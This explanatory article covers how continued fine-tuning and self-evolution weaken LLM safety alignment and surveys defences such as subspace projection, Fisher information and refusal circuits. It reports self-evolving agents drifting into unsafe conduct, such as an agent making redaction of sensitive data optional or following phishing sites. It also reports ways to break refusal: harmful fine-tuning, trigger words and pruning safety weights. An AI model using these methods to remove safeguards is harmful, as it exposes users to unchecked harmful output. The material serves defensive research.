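# Protecting alignment during continual learning: subspace constraints, weight consolidation and alignment-aware updates

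## How continued training can weaken alignment

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers usually set in stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text gives the model language and general knowledge. Fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples teaches it to follow instructions. Alignment training, often with human feedback, fits its answers to what people want, which includes refusing harmful requests. After these stages, a company may fine-tune the aligned model on its own documents, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may train on tasks it has invented. Each further round changes the weights that the aligned behaviour depends on, which can weaken that behaviour. Research on protecting alignment during continual learning aims to let a model keep learning without this loss.

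### Updates, forgetting and drift

Training proceeds by gradient updates. For a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far the model's predictions fall from the desired text. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and the training algorithm moves every weight a little the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t updates, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48. The formula has no term for earlier tasks, so a weight that matters for refusing a request changes like any other if the new examples give it a nonzero gradient.

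Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data streams. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), defines the goal as a low total loss across all the tasks in the sequence. But while the model trains on the fifth task, the algorithm often sees only that task's data, and performance on the first four can drop sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting. General remedies include replaying old examples, penalising changes to important weights and adding separate modules for new tasks. All of them must balance stability (keeping what the model has learned) against plasticity (its ability to learn more).

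Alignment is one of the things a model can forget. Alignment drift is the fall in an alignment score between the reference model, meaning the aligned checkpoint θ₀, and the model after t updates:

Dₜ = S(θ₀) − S(θₜ)

If the reference model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and the updated model refuses 80 of the same 100, the drift is 15 percentage points. The score has to measure alignment itself, because a model can forget a capability without becoming less safe (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*).

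Researchers mostly rely on refusal rate (the share of harmful requests the model declines), attack success rate (the share it answers) and judged harmfulness, for which a second model grades each answer. Judged harmfulness depends a good deal on the cut-off score. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 and reported the share that got a 5 as the harmfulness rate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the same scale on one benchmark and counted every score below 5 as safe, although the grading instructions give a 4 to answers that contain explicitly prohibited content.

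These scores can also miss problems. A model may look safe because it has become incompetent. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned for more epochs (full passes through the data), the harmfulness rate did not keep rising, and they suspected that overfitting had damaged the model's ability to answer harmful requests too. A fixed set of test prompts can also miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each containing three "magic words", together with 100 refusals. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when they added the magic words. Refusal is also only a small part of what people mean by alignment, so a model could lose its honesty or start overstepping its permissions without changing these scores.

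### Four technical terms

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than training all of a model's weights. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical share below 1%. The product BA can still alter every entry of W, so training few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

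An update to a model with n weights is a list of n numbers, or equivalently an arrow in n-dimensional space. A subspace is the set of all arrows made by scaling and adding a few chosen ones. With three weights, the arrows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate a plane that contains every update that leaves the third weight unchanged.

Orthogonal projection splits an update into a part inside a subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and a defence can apply only the perpendicular part. If a model has two weights and its refusals depend on their sum, the direction to protect is (1, 1). An update of (3, 1) splits into (2, 2), which lies along that direction, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Applying only (1, −1) raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. In general, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected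 subspace, the defence replaces an update g with g − UUᵀg.

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in a weight alters the model's output probabilities on given data. For a single weight θ, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability, F = E[(∂ log p / ∂θ)²], taken over the model's own outputs. For example, a model might refuse a request with probability 0.90 and otherwise comply. If raising weight a by 0.1 lowers the probability of refusal to 0.88, and raising weight b by the same amount lowers it to 0.898, the slope for weight a is ten times as steep. Because the slope is squared, the Fisher information of weight a is a hundred times as large (about 0.44 against 0.0044). A defence that uses Fisher information to decide which weights to protect would therefore restrict changes to weight a much more than changes to weight b.

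### Drift without harmful intent

In an early demonstration from 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models for one epoch on popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain instructions with helpful answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, pairs instructions with images. The researchers then tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories.

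| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage (ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%), but the results from benign data are the relevant ones for continual learning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, and malware and fraud were among the categories most affected. Mixing between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to roughly 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. The paper offers two possible explanations, catastrophic forgetting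 and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless.

Both of those models are obsolete, and fine-tuning once on a dataset someone chose is a mild case of continual learning. Self-evolution goes further, because the system generates its own tasks, data or feedback. Shao and colleagues tested how self-evolution that changes a model's weights affects safety, by comparing publicly released models from three systems before and after self-training.

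In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them. Its reward for proposing a task depends on how learnable the task is, and its reward for solving one depends on whether the answer is correct. A Python interpreter checks the results. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks within them, then trains an agent on the resulting attempts. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, builds a curriculum of harder tasks from its recent failures. None of these systems is trained on safety or designed to remove it.

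The Absolute-Zero models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter AgentGen model all scored lower on safety after self-training. The researchers reran Absolute-Zero on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers trended downwards through the run, so safety seems to have eroded gradually rather than suddenly. SEAgent became less safe in most risk categories. Before self-training it refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

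The drop occurred even where the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out harmful content would not have prevented it. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one evolved model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

The Absolute-Zero runs are limited evidence about commercial assistants, because they began from base and coding models that had not been fully trained as chat assistants and so had less alignment to lose. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of self-generated data from the effect of any equally long training on code.

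### Reversion towards pretraining

Forgetting might scatter a model's behaviour in any direction. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it has a preferred one, back towards the behaviour that pretraining produced. Their argument treats the model as a data compressor. A model that predicts a dataset well can encode it in few bits, so its compression rate on the dataset can stand in for its loss. Let D₁ be the large pretraining set, D₂ the much smaller alignment set and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for the normalised compression rates on D₁ and D₂, where a higher rate means a worse fit. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, their theorem states that

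dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where both derivatives are positive and Θ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times the size of the alignment set, a little new data worsens the fit to the alignment set about 10,000 times as fast. The authors compare this to two springs in series, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

The theorem assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets jointly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning comes last and does not revisit the pretraining data. The theorem is therefore better treated as a simplified description than as a proof of how fine-tuning behaves.

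Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, "resistance", is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state should be easier than moving it forward. They saved three successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run and collected each one's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier answers (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The margins vary a lot, from 0.2268 against 0.3229 down to 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the smallest gap could easily be noise.

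"Rebound" means that a more deeply aligned model should lose its alignment faster. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety dropped faster and to a lower level before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses this account as its theoretical basis.

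If rebound holds generally, more alignment training before deployment is a weak protection against later updates. But the rebound experiments used data chosen to oppose the alignment, so they do not show that benign training has the same effect. Reversion also does not fit all of the self-evolution results. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, so a return to pretrained behaviour cannot easily explain why their safety fell.

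### Drift when the weights stay fixed

A system can also change without any update to its weights. It may store notes from past tasks in a memory, write itself new tools or rewrite its own instructions, and a person can at least read a changed instruction file. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are inscrutable and can move the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developers tested. It gives weight-based updates as an example of inscrutable updates.

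The tension between stability and plasticity remains even when weights are fixed. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on changing streams of tasks while several methods revised its prompts, memory or skills. One method, which rewrites the system prompt, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.3% on a group of tasks that required the agent to ask for missing information. Accuracy on that group fell back to 56.3% after the stream moved on to tasks where such questions were unnecessary.

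Safety can weaken in the same way. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 48 task sequences for a simulated personal assistant with access to email, calendars, finances and health records. In each sequence, the agent first works through ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off revision, give the agent new tasks that it can complete safely, and compare it with an agent that never revised itself. One agent, for example, wrote itself a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional instead of the default.

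With three recent models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unevolved agents failed none. This overstates the effect, because the search procedure looked for cases where the evolved agent failed and its counterpart stayed safe. A fairer comparison includes every candidate task the search produced. On those tasks, evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unevolved agents failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). These tasks still came from a search for failures, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The evolved agents also completed more of the 720 tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), which is why a developer would want them to evolve. Constraining weight updates would not prevent these failures, because the agents evolved without any change to their weights.

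Researchers have developed three families of defence against alignment drift caused by weight changes. Subspace constraints remove or shrink the part of an update that lies along directions that alignment seems to depend on. Selective consolidation penalises or blocks changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for alignment. Alignment-aware updates use alignment data or measurements during training to adjust the loss, the choice of examples or the direction of each step.

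## Finding the weights and directions to protect

A defence that restricts only part of each update needs a list of the weights, or a set of directions in weight space, that the aligned behaviour depends on. Researchers use four main procedures to find these weights or directions. One needs only the weights of two models, while the other three also need examples of harmful requests and refusals.

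### Decomposing the weight change

This procedure compares an aligned model with its base model, the checkpoint that had only been through pretraining. For each weight matrix, the developer subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights to get the change Δ. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then rewrites Δ as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each term, the unit vector v is the pattern the layer's input is matched against, the unit vector u is the pattern added to the layer's output, and the singular value σ is the strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares sum to 10.25, and the first term contributes 9 of that, or 88% of the change's squared size.

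The developer keeps the first k of the u vectors as the columns of a matrix U, then computes one projection matrix, P = UUᵀ, for each weight matrix. A defence can use P to keep or remove the part of a later update that lies in the candidate subspace.

SafeLoRA, a defence that also starts from this pair of models, needs no data or training (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). But Δ contains everything the model learned in post-training, from refusal to following instructions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues therefore also built a narrower version in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They fine-tuned base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and decomposed the resulting weight change. Both versions rank directions by how far the weights moved, which doesn't directly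 measure how much refusal depends on them.

### Leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information

Fisher information measures that dependence more directly. The input is the aligned model and a set of safety examples, usually harmful requests with refusals. For each example, the developer computes the gradient g of the log-probability of the response, a list with one number per weight, and averages the products:

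F = E[g gᵀ]

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix F holds the Fisher information of each weight. The other entries show whether two weights affect the response together. Each eigenvector of F is a direction, and its eigenvalue is roughly the average squared change in log-probability for a unit step along it. The output is the subspace spanned by the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

In the earlier example, the model's refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, so every gradient is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and all four entries of F are 1. The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, so only the direction (1, 1) needs protection. The diagonal alone gives both weights the same importance, which suggests holding both still.

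The full matrix F is usually too large to compute. Even for a LoRA correction with 65,536 trainable parameters, it has about 4.3 billion entries. But if the developer estimates F from 200 examples, at most 200 of its eigenvalues are nonzero, and the developer can find them from a 200 by 200 table of dot products between the examples' gradients. The result depends on which examples the developer chose, and it applies only to small steps from the weights at which the gradients were computed.

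### Scores for weights and low-rank components

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to find the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat that contribute only to safety. They used a safety set, which paired 420 harmful instructions with the model's refusals, and a utility set of ordinary instructions and answers.

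One of their scores, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight W were set to zero. It multiplies the weight by its gradient, takes the absolute value and averages over the examples:

I(W) = E|W · ∂L/∂W|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. The researchers scored every weight on both sets and selected those that ranked highest for safety, excluding any that also ranked high for utility.

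They used a similar method for low-rank components. For each weight matrix W they collected the layer's inputs X while the model processed its responses, and applied SVD to the outputs WX. This gives the output directions that matter most on a set of examples. With Πˢ as the projection onto the leading safety directions and Πᵘ as the projection onto the leading utility directions, the part of the matrix that serves only safety is

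(I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

Removing the isolated parts broke the 7-billion-parameter model's safety with at most a modest loss of general accuracy. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights pushed the attack success rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. One low-rank removal left accuracy at 58% and raised the attack success rate to 71% on ordinary prompts and 97% on prompts with an adversarial suffix.

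Subtracting utility was essential. Deleting the top safety weights without this step lowered accuracy to about 35%, and deleting only the most important safety component out of 4,096 lowered it to 38%. The weights that matter most for refusing also matter for nearly everything else the model does. The overlap was smaller in the model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in its attention layers, which move information between positions.

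In the experiment that matters more for a defence, they froze the top-scoring safety weights and then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

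Freezing helped only against very short training. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights lowered the attack success rate by only five points. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. So even if the original model needs a weight to refuse, freezing that weight may not be enough to keep the model refusing. Both models come from the same older family. The test also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which probably inflates the rates.

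### Tracing what causes refusal

The remaining procedure is to look for a mechanism and test it by intervening. Some researchers look in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They often average the activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones and treat the difference as a candidate direction. Ponkshe and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing such a direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Because this direction is in activation space, people designing a defence still have to work out which weight changes would disturb it.

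Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched the weights instead, for a "refusal circuit", meaning a small set of components that can produce refusals without the others. Their input was a model and 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. They attached an on/off switch to every row of the weight matrices in the MLP layers, kept the weights themselves fixed and trained only the switches. The training loss had three parts:

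- the loss on refusals when only the selected rows are on
- the loss on compliant answers when only the other rows are on
- a penalty on the number of selected rows

The output is a list of rows, which for the base model Llama-3-8B contained 10,376 entries, less than 1% of the rows available. The researchers then tested the circuits on harmful questions from a different dataset. The intact base models refused between 16% and 48% of the questions. Every model refused all of them when only its circuit was switched on, and none of them when only its circuit was switched off.

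However, the objective includes no harmless requests, so a circuit that produces refusals for every request would satisfy it equally well. Comparing the effect of deleting the circuit with that of random deletions is a better check on whether the circuit is special. The next table shows attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Same number of random rows removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
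| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

The circuit clearly matters much more than a random selection in Llama and Mistral, but random damage accounts for more than half of the rise in Qwen.

### Testing whether the directions belong to safety

All four procedures find parts of a model that refusal depends on, but other abilities may depend on the same parts. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this for subspaces in four experiments on five open models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They obtained their candidate subspaces from SVD of the weight change, using both the general version and the narrower one trained on safe answers.

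In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs. They kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace, and did the same with a random subspace of equal size as a control. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update, but the candidate subspace did not. The share of an update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for both kinds of update and for random subspaces.

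The candidate directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. The next two tables show the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Harmfulness is the average grade, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful requests.

| Maths training: accuracy | Before training | Full update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
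| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% |

| Harmful training: harmfulness | Before training | Full update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
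| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify whatever the model is learning, helpful or harmful. The two smallest models fit that description well, but the two 7-billion-parameter models fit it less well. In those larger models, the alignment directions raised harmfulness noticeably more than random ones did but made almost no difference to maths accuracy. These are single values without error ranges, and a one-point difference in accuracy could be noise, but the directions seem to amplify helpful and harmful learning less equally in the larger models than the paper's conclusion implies.

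The second experiment is closer to how a defence would work. The researchers trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then projected the update away from the candidate subspace. They hoped this would remove the harmful part of the update and keep the part that helped with maths.

On Llama-2 7B, the mixed training raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Removing half of the directions, chosen using the alignment subspace, gave 25% accuracy and 2.15 harmfulness, and removing a random half gave the same results. On Qwen-2.5 3B, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69 with the alignment subspace, against 64% and 1.57 with a random one. Only Llama-3.2 1B did better on both measures with the alignment subspace (25% and 3.05, against 22% and 3.19). The paper's text describes these figures as projection away from the subspace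 and its table caption as projection onto it, but either way about half of the directions are removed at the halfway setting.

The comparison with random directions is needed because any method that shrinks an update tends to make a model less harmful. Halving the learning rate or stopping training early, for example, makes the model learn less of both the harmful material and the maths. A selective defence has to remove more harm for the same loss of learning. On Llama-2 7B, projection removed about 69% of the rise in harmfulness and only half of the gain in accuracy, but a random projection did equally well, so these figures aren't evidence that the method was selective. General incompetence doesn't explain the fall in harmfulness, at least in the two smaller Qwen models. Their scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point, and they refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests.

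Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so the third experiment compared the updates with each other. For each pair of updates, the researchers measured how much the subspaces spanned by their leading directions overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (one contains the other). If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because both change safety. Instead, the largest overlap was between the helpful and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the helpful and safety updates in the models trained only on safe answers. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict.

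This measure ignores sign, so two updates that change the same weights by opposite amounts score 1, just as two identical updates do. A high overlap between helpful and harmful training therefore shows that both change the model along the same directions, but not that they have the same effect. Some of the overlap may also arise because both updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings.

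The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations. The researchers ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models and recorded the activations at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts. But the measure gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and a signal that varies little could still determine whether a model refuses. The researchers accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety.

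### Essential but not exclusive

These results count against subspaces derived from weight differences, but the researchers did not test the Fisher eigenvectors. SVD of the weight change would rank highest the weights that alignment training moved furthest, even if moving them had little effect on refusal. Fisher information would favour weights with a large effect on refusal, even if training moved them only slightly.

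Fisher eigenvectors computed on refusals alone are still not exclusive to safety, because they should include any direction the model needs to write a coherent sentence. The top safety weights of Wei and colleagues had the same problem before they removed the weights that also mattered for utility.

A subspace is essential to safety if changes inside it break refusal, and exclusive if those changes affect nothing else. A defence may only need the subspace to be essential. Blocking updates in an essential but shared subspace still protects refusal, but the new task loses whatever it would have learned there. How much it loses depends on how much of its update lies inside the subspace. If an update is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, protecting ten of them removes about 0.24% of its squared size. Ponkshe and colleagues found roughly this even spread, so protecting a small subspace should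 have little effect on learning the new task.

The harder problem is whether a small subspace protects enough. In their first experiment on Llama-2 7B, keeping only the part of the update in the top 1% of alignment directions raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full update raised it to 3.41. Nearly all the increase therefore depended on the other 99%. The effects of the two parts don't simply add up, but blocking the top 1% would probably have left most of the harm in place.

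Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that about ten directions are enough if they come instead from the gradient of the loss on a refusal. They arrange this gradient in the shape of each weight matrix and apply SVD to the result. The method is related to the Fisher procedure, but it decomposes one gradient rather than averaging products over many gradients.

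In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared norm, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The directions from a single refusal also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch. Part of the difference between safety and maths may arise because refusals are short and repetitive, while worked maths solutions are long and varied. The rank of a layer's gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens used to compute it.

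Their defence recomputes the directions at every training step. It computes a task gradient from a batch of 64 examples and a safety gradient from one refusal. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the task step would make the refusal less likely, so the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the top safety directions. Otherwise, the update goes ahead unchanged. The researchers tested this on three models, training each for five epochs. They scored maths by exact-match accuracy and code by word overlap with a reference answer.

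| Model and training data | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with projection | Task score, ordinary | Task score, projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
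| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

The method also worked when the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples. Attacks on Llama succeeded 1.9% of the time after this training, compared with 95.5% without projection. Enlarging the protected subspace to 100 or 1,000 directions visibly lowered maths accuracy, and the researchers recommend using 10 to 20.

If these results hold up, they are strong evidence that selective protection can work, because harm fell almost to zero and learning barely changed. Zhang and colleagues found that safety and task gradients mostly point against each other, which is only possible if they share directions, so the results do not show that safety and capability occupy separate directions. The shared directions fit the overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues measured without regard to sign. The successful method used the sign to intervene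 only when the gradients conflicted, and it used the current gradient instead of a past weight change. The unsuccessful method removed a fixed subspace from a finished update.

The attack success rates fell well below those of the original models in every row of the table, so the method added safety as well as preserving it, but the main results do not test whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. The theoretical argument that learning slows only slightly assumes that the safety subspace is random relative to the task gradient, but the measured conflict between them contradicts this assumption.

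### Refusal circuits are not unique or fixed

There may also be no single correct circuit to find. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same checkpoint, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.26 (the number of shared rows divided by the number that appear in either circuit). At that overlap, two circuits of 10,000 rows would share about 4,100. This is far above chance, since random selections of that size would overlap by less than 0.01, but most of each circuit still differed from run to run.

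The researchers take this as a sign that the model implements refusal redundantly, but removing one circuit almost eliminated refusals in their own experiment. If the circuits were true substitutes, the model should have kept refusing using the others. One explanation is that the rows the circuits share are essential for refusal, while the rest are partly interchangeable. If so, a defence could protect only the rows that recur across several searches, though the researchers did not test this.

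They also tracked the circuit in Llama-3-8B through the early checkpoints of safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and the base model's circuit had an overlap of only about 0.60 with those found several steps later. Starting from the previous circuit biases the search towards similar ones, so the true change may be larger. A circuit extracted from the base model is therefore an unreliable guide to what the aligned model uses.

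The choice of circuit still mattered. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the rows of one circuit and compared the result with training the same number of random rows, using four random seeds for each model. The average attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random rows for Llama-3-8B, 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. After supervised training on refusals, restricted to the circuit, the Llama model refused only 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary LoRA training. But on harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, its attack success rate fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary LoRA training lowered it to 50.5%.

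## Projecting gradients away from protected directions

Once a developer has chosen a set of directions to protect, the simplest defence is to project every update away from them. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new task and the columns of V are the protected directions (as perpendicular unit vectors), the model trains on

g̃ = g − VVᵀg

### Protection to first order

Let Lₛ be the safety loss, meaning the loss on a set of refusals, and let gₛ be its gradient. A small change Δ in the weights changes the safety loss as follows, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature:

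Lₛ(θ + Δ) ≈ Lₛ(θ) + gₛᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The projected step is Δ = −ηg̃. If gₛ lies inside the protected subspace, it is perpendicular to g̃, so the middle term is zero, but the curvature term remains.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both zero, and a safety loss of 1 − a + ½b². Its safety gradient is (−1, 0), so the first axis is the direction to protect. With a task gradient of (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step moves the weights to (−0.03, −0.04) and raises the safety loss by 0.0308. The projected step moves them to (0, −0.04) and raises it by only 0.0008, but these small rises can add up over thousands of steps. The step also changes the safety gradient to (−1, −0.04), so the first axis is no longer exactly the direction to protect.

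Zhang and colleagues prove that one projected step raises the safety loss by at most ½Cη²‖g̃‖², where η is the learning rate, g̃ is the projected gradient and C is an upper limit on the curvature. The proof assumes that the whole safety gradient lies in the protected subspace, but the ten directions they protected in Llama held only 85% of its squared norm, so a step can still change the safety loss to first order. The proof also covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which can reintroduce a component along the protected directions.

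### The loss of task progress

A step of −ηd lowers the task loss by about η(g·d). With g = (3, 4), an ordinary step makes 25η of progress. Protecting the first axis changes the direction to (0, 4), which makes 16η of progress, so the projection has cost 9/25, or 36%. In general, the share of first-order progress lost is

‖Vᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

This is the share of the squared gradient that lies inside the protected subspace. It can differ greatly from the subspace's share of all dimensions. In the example, half of the dimensions are protected and the share is 36%, but it would be 100% if the gradient were (5, 0) and 0% if it were (0, 5).

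The two shares agree on average only if the gradient has no tendency to point towards or away from the subspace. Under that assumption, Zhang and colleagues show that protecting k directions in a matrix with d rows slows their convergence bound by a factor of d/(d − k). Protecting 100 directions out of 4,096 would therefore slow it by only 2.5%. Maths accuracy nevertheless fell with that many directions protected, which suggests that maths gradients lie along the safety directions more than chance would predict.

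A small enough projected step still lowers the task loss unless the whole gradient lies inside the protected subspace, because g·g̃ = ‖g̃‖². Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that no other direction perpendicular to the protected ones lowers the task loss faster. The 36% reduction applies to each step, and a model may still reach the same task performance more slowly.

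### Projecting always or only on conflict

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, project every update. When the network finishes a task, their method computes the gradient of its score for the correct answer on a sample of that task's examples. It subtracts from each new gradient the parts that lie along gradients already stored, then stores the remainder, so the stored vectors v₁, v₂, … are all perpendicular. During later tasks, every update follows the rule

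g̃ = g − Σᵢ (g·vᵢ / vᵢ·vᵢ) vᵢ

This is the same as g − VVᵀg, except that the vectors need not have unit length.

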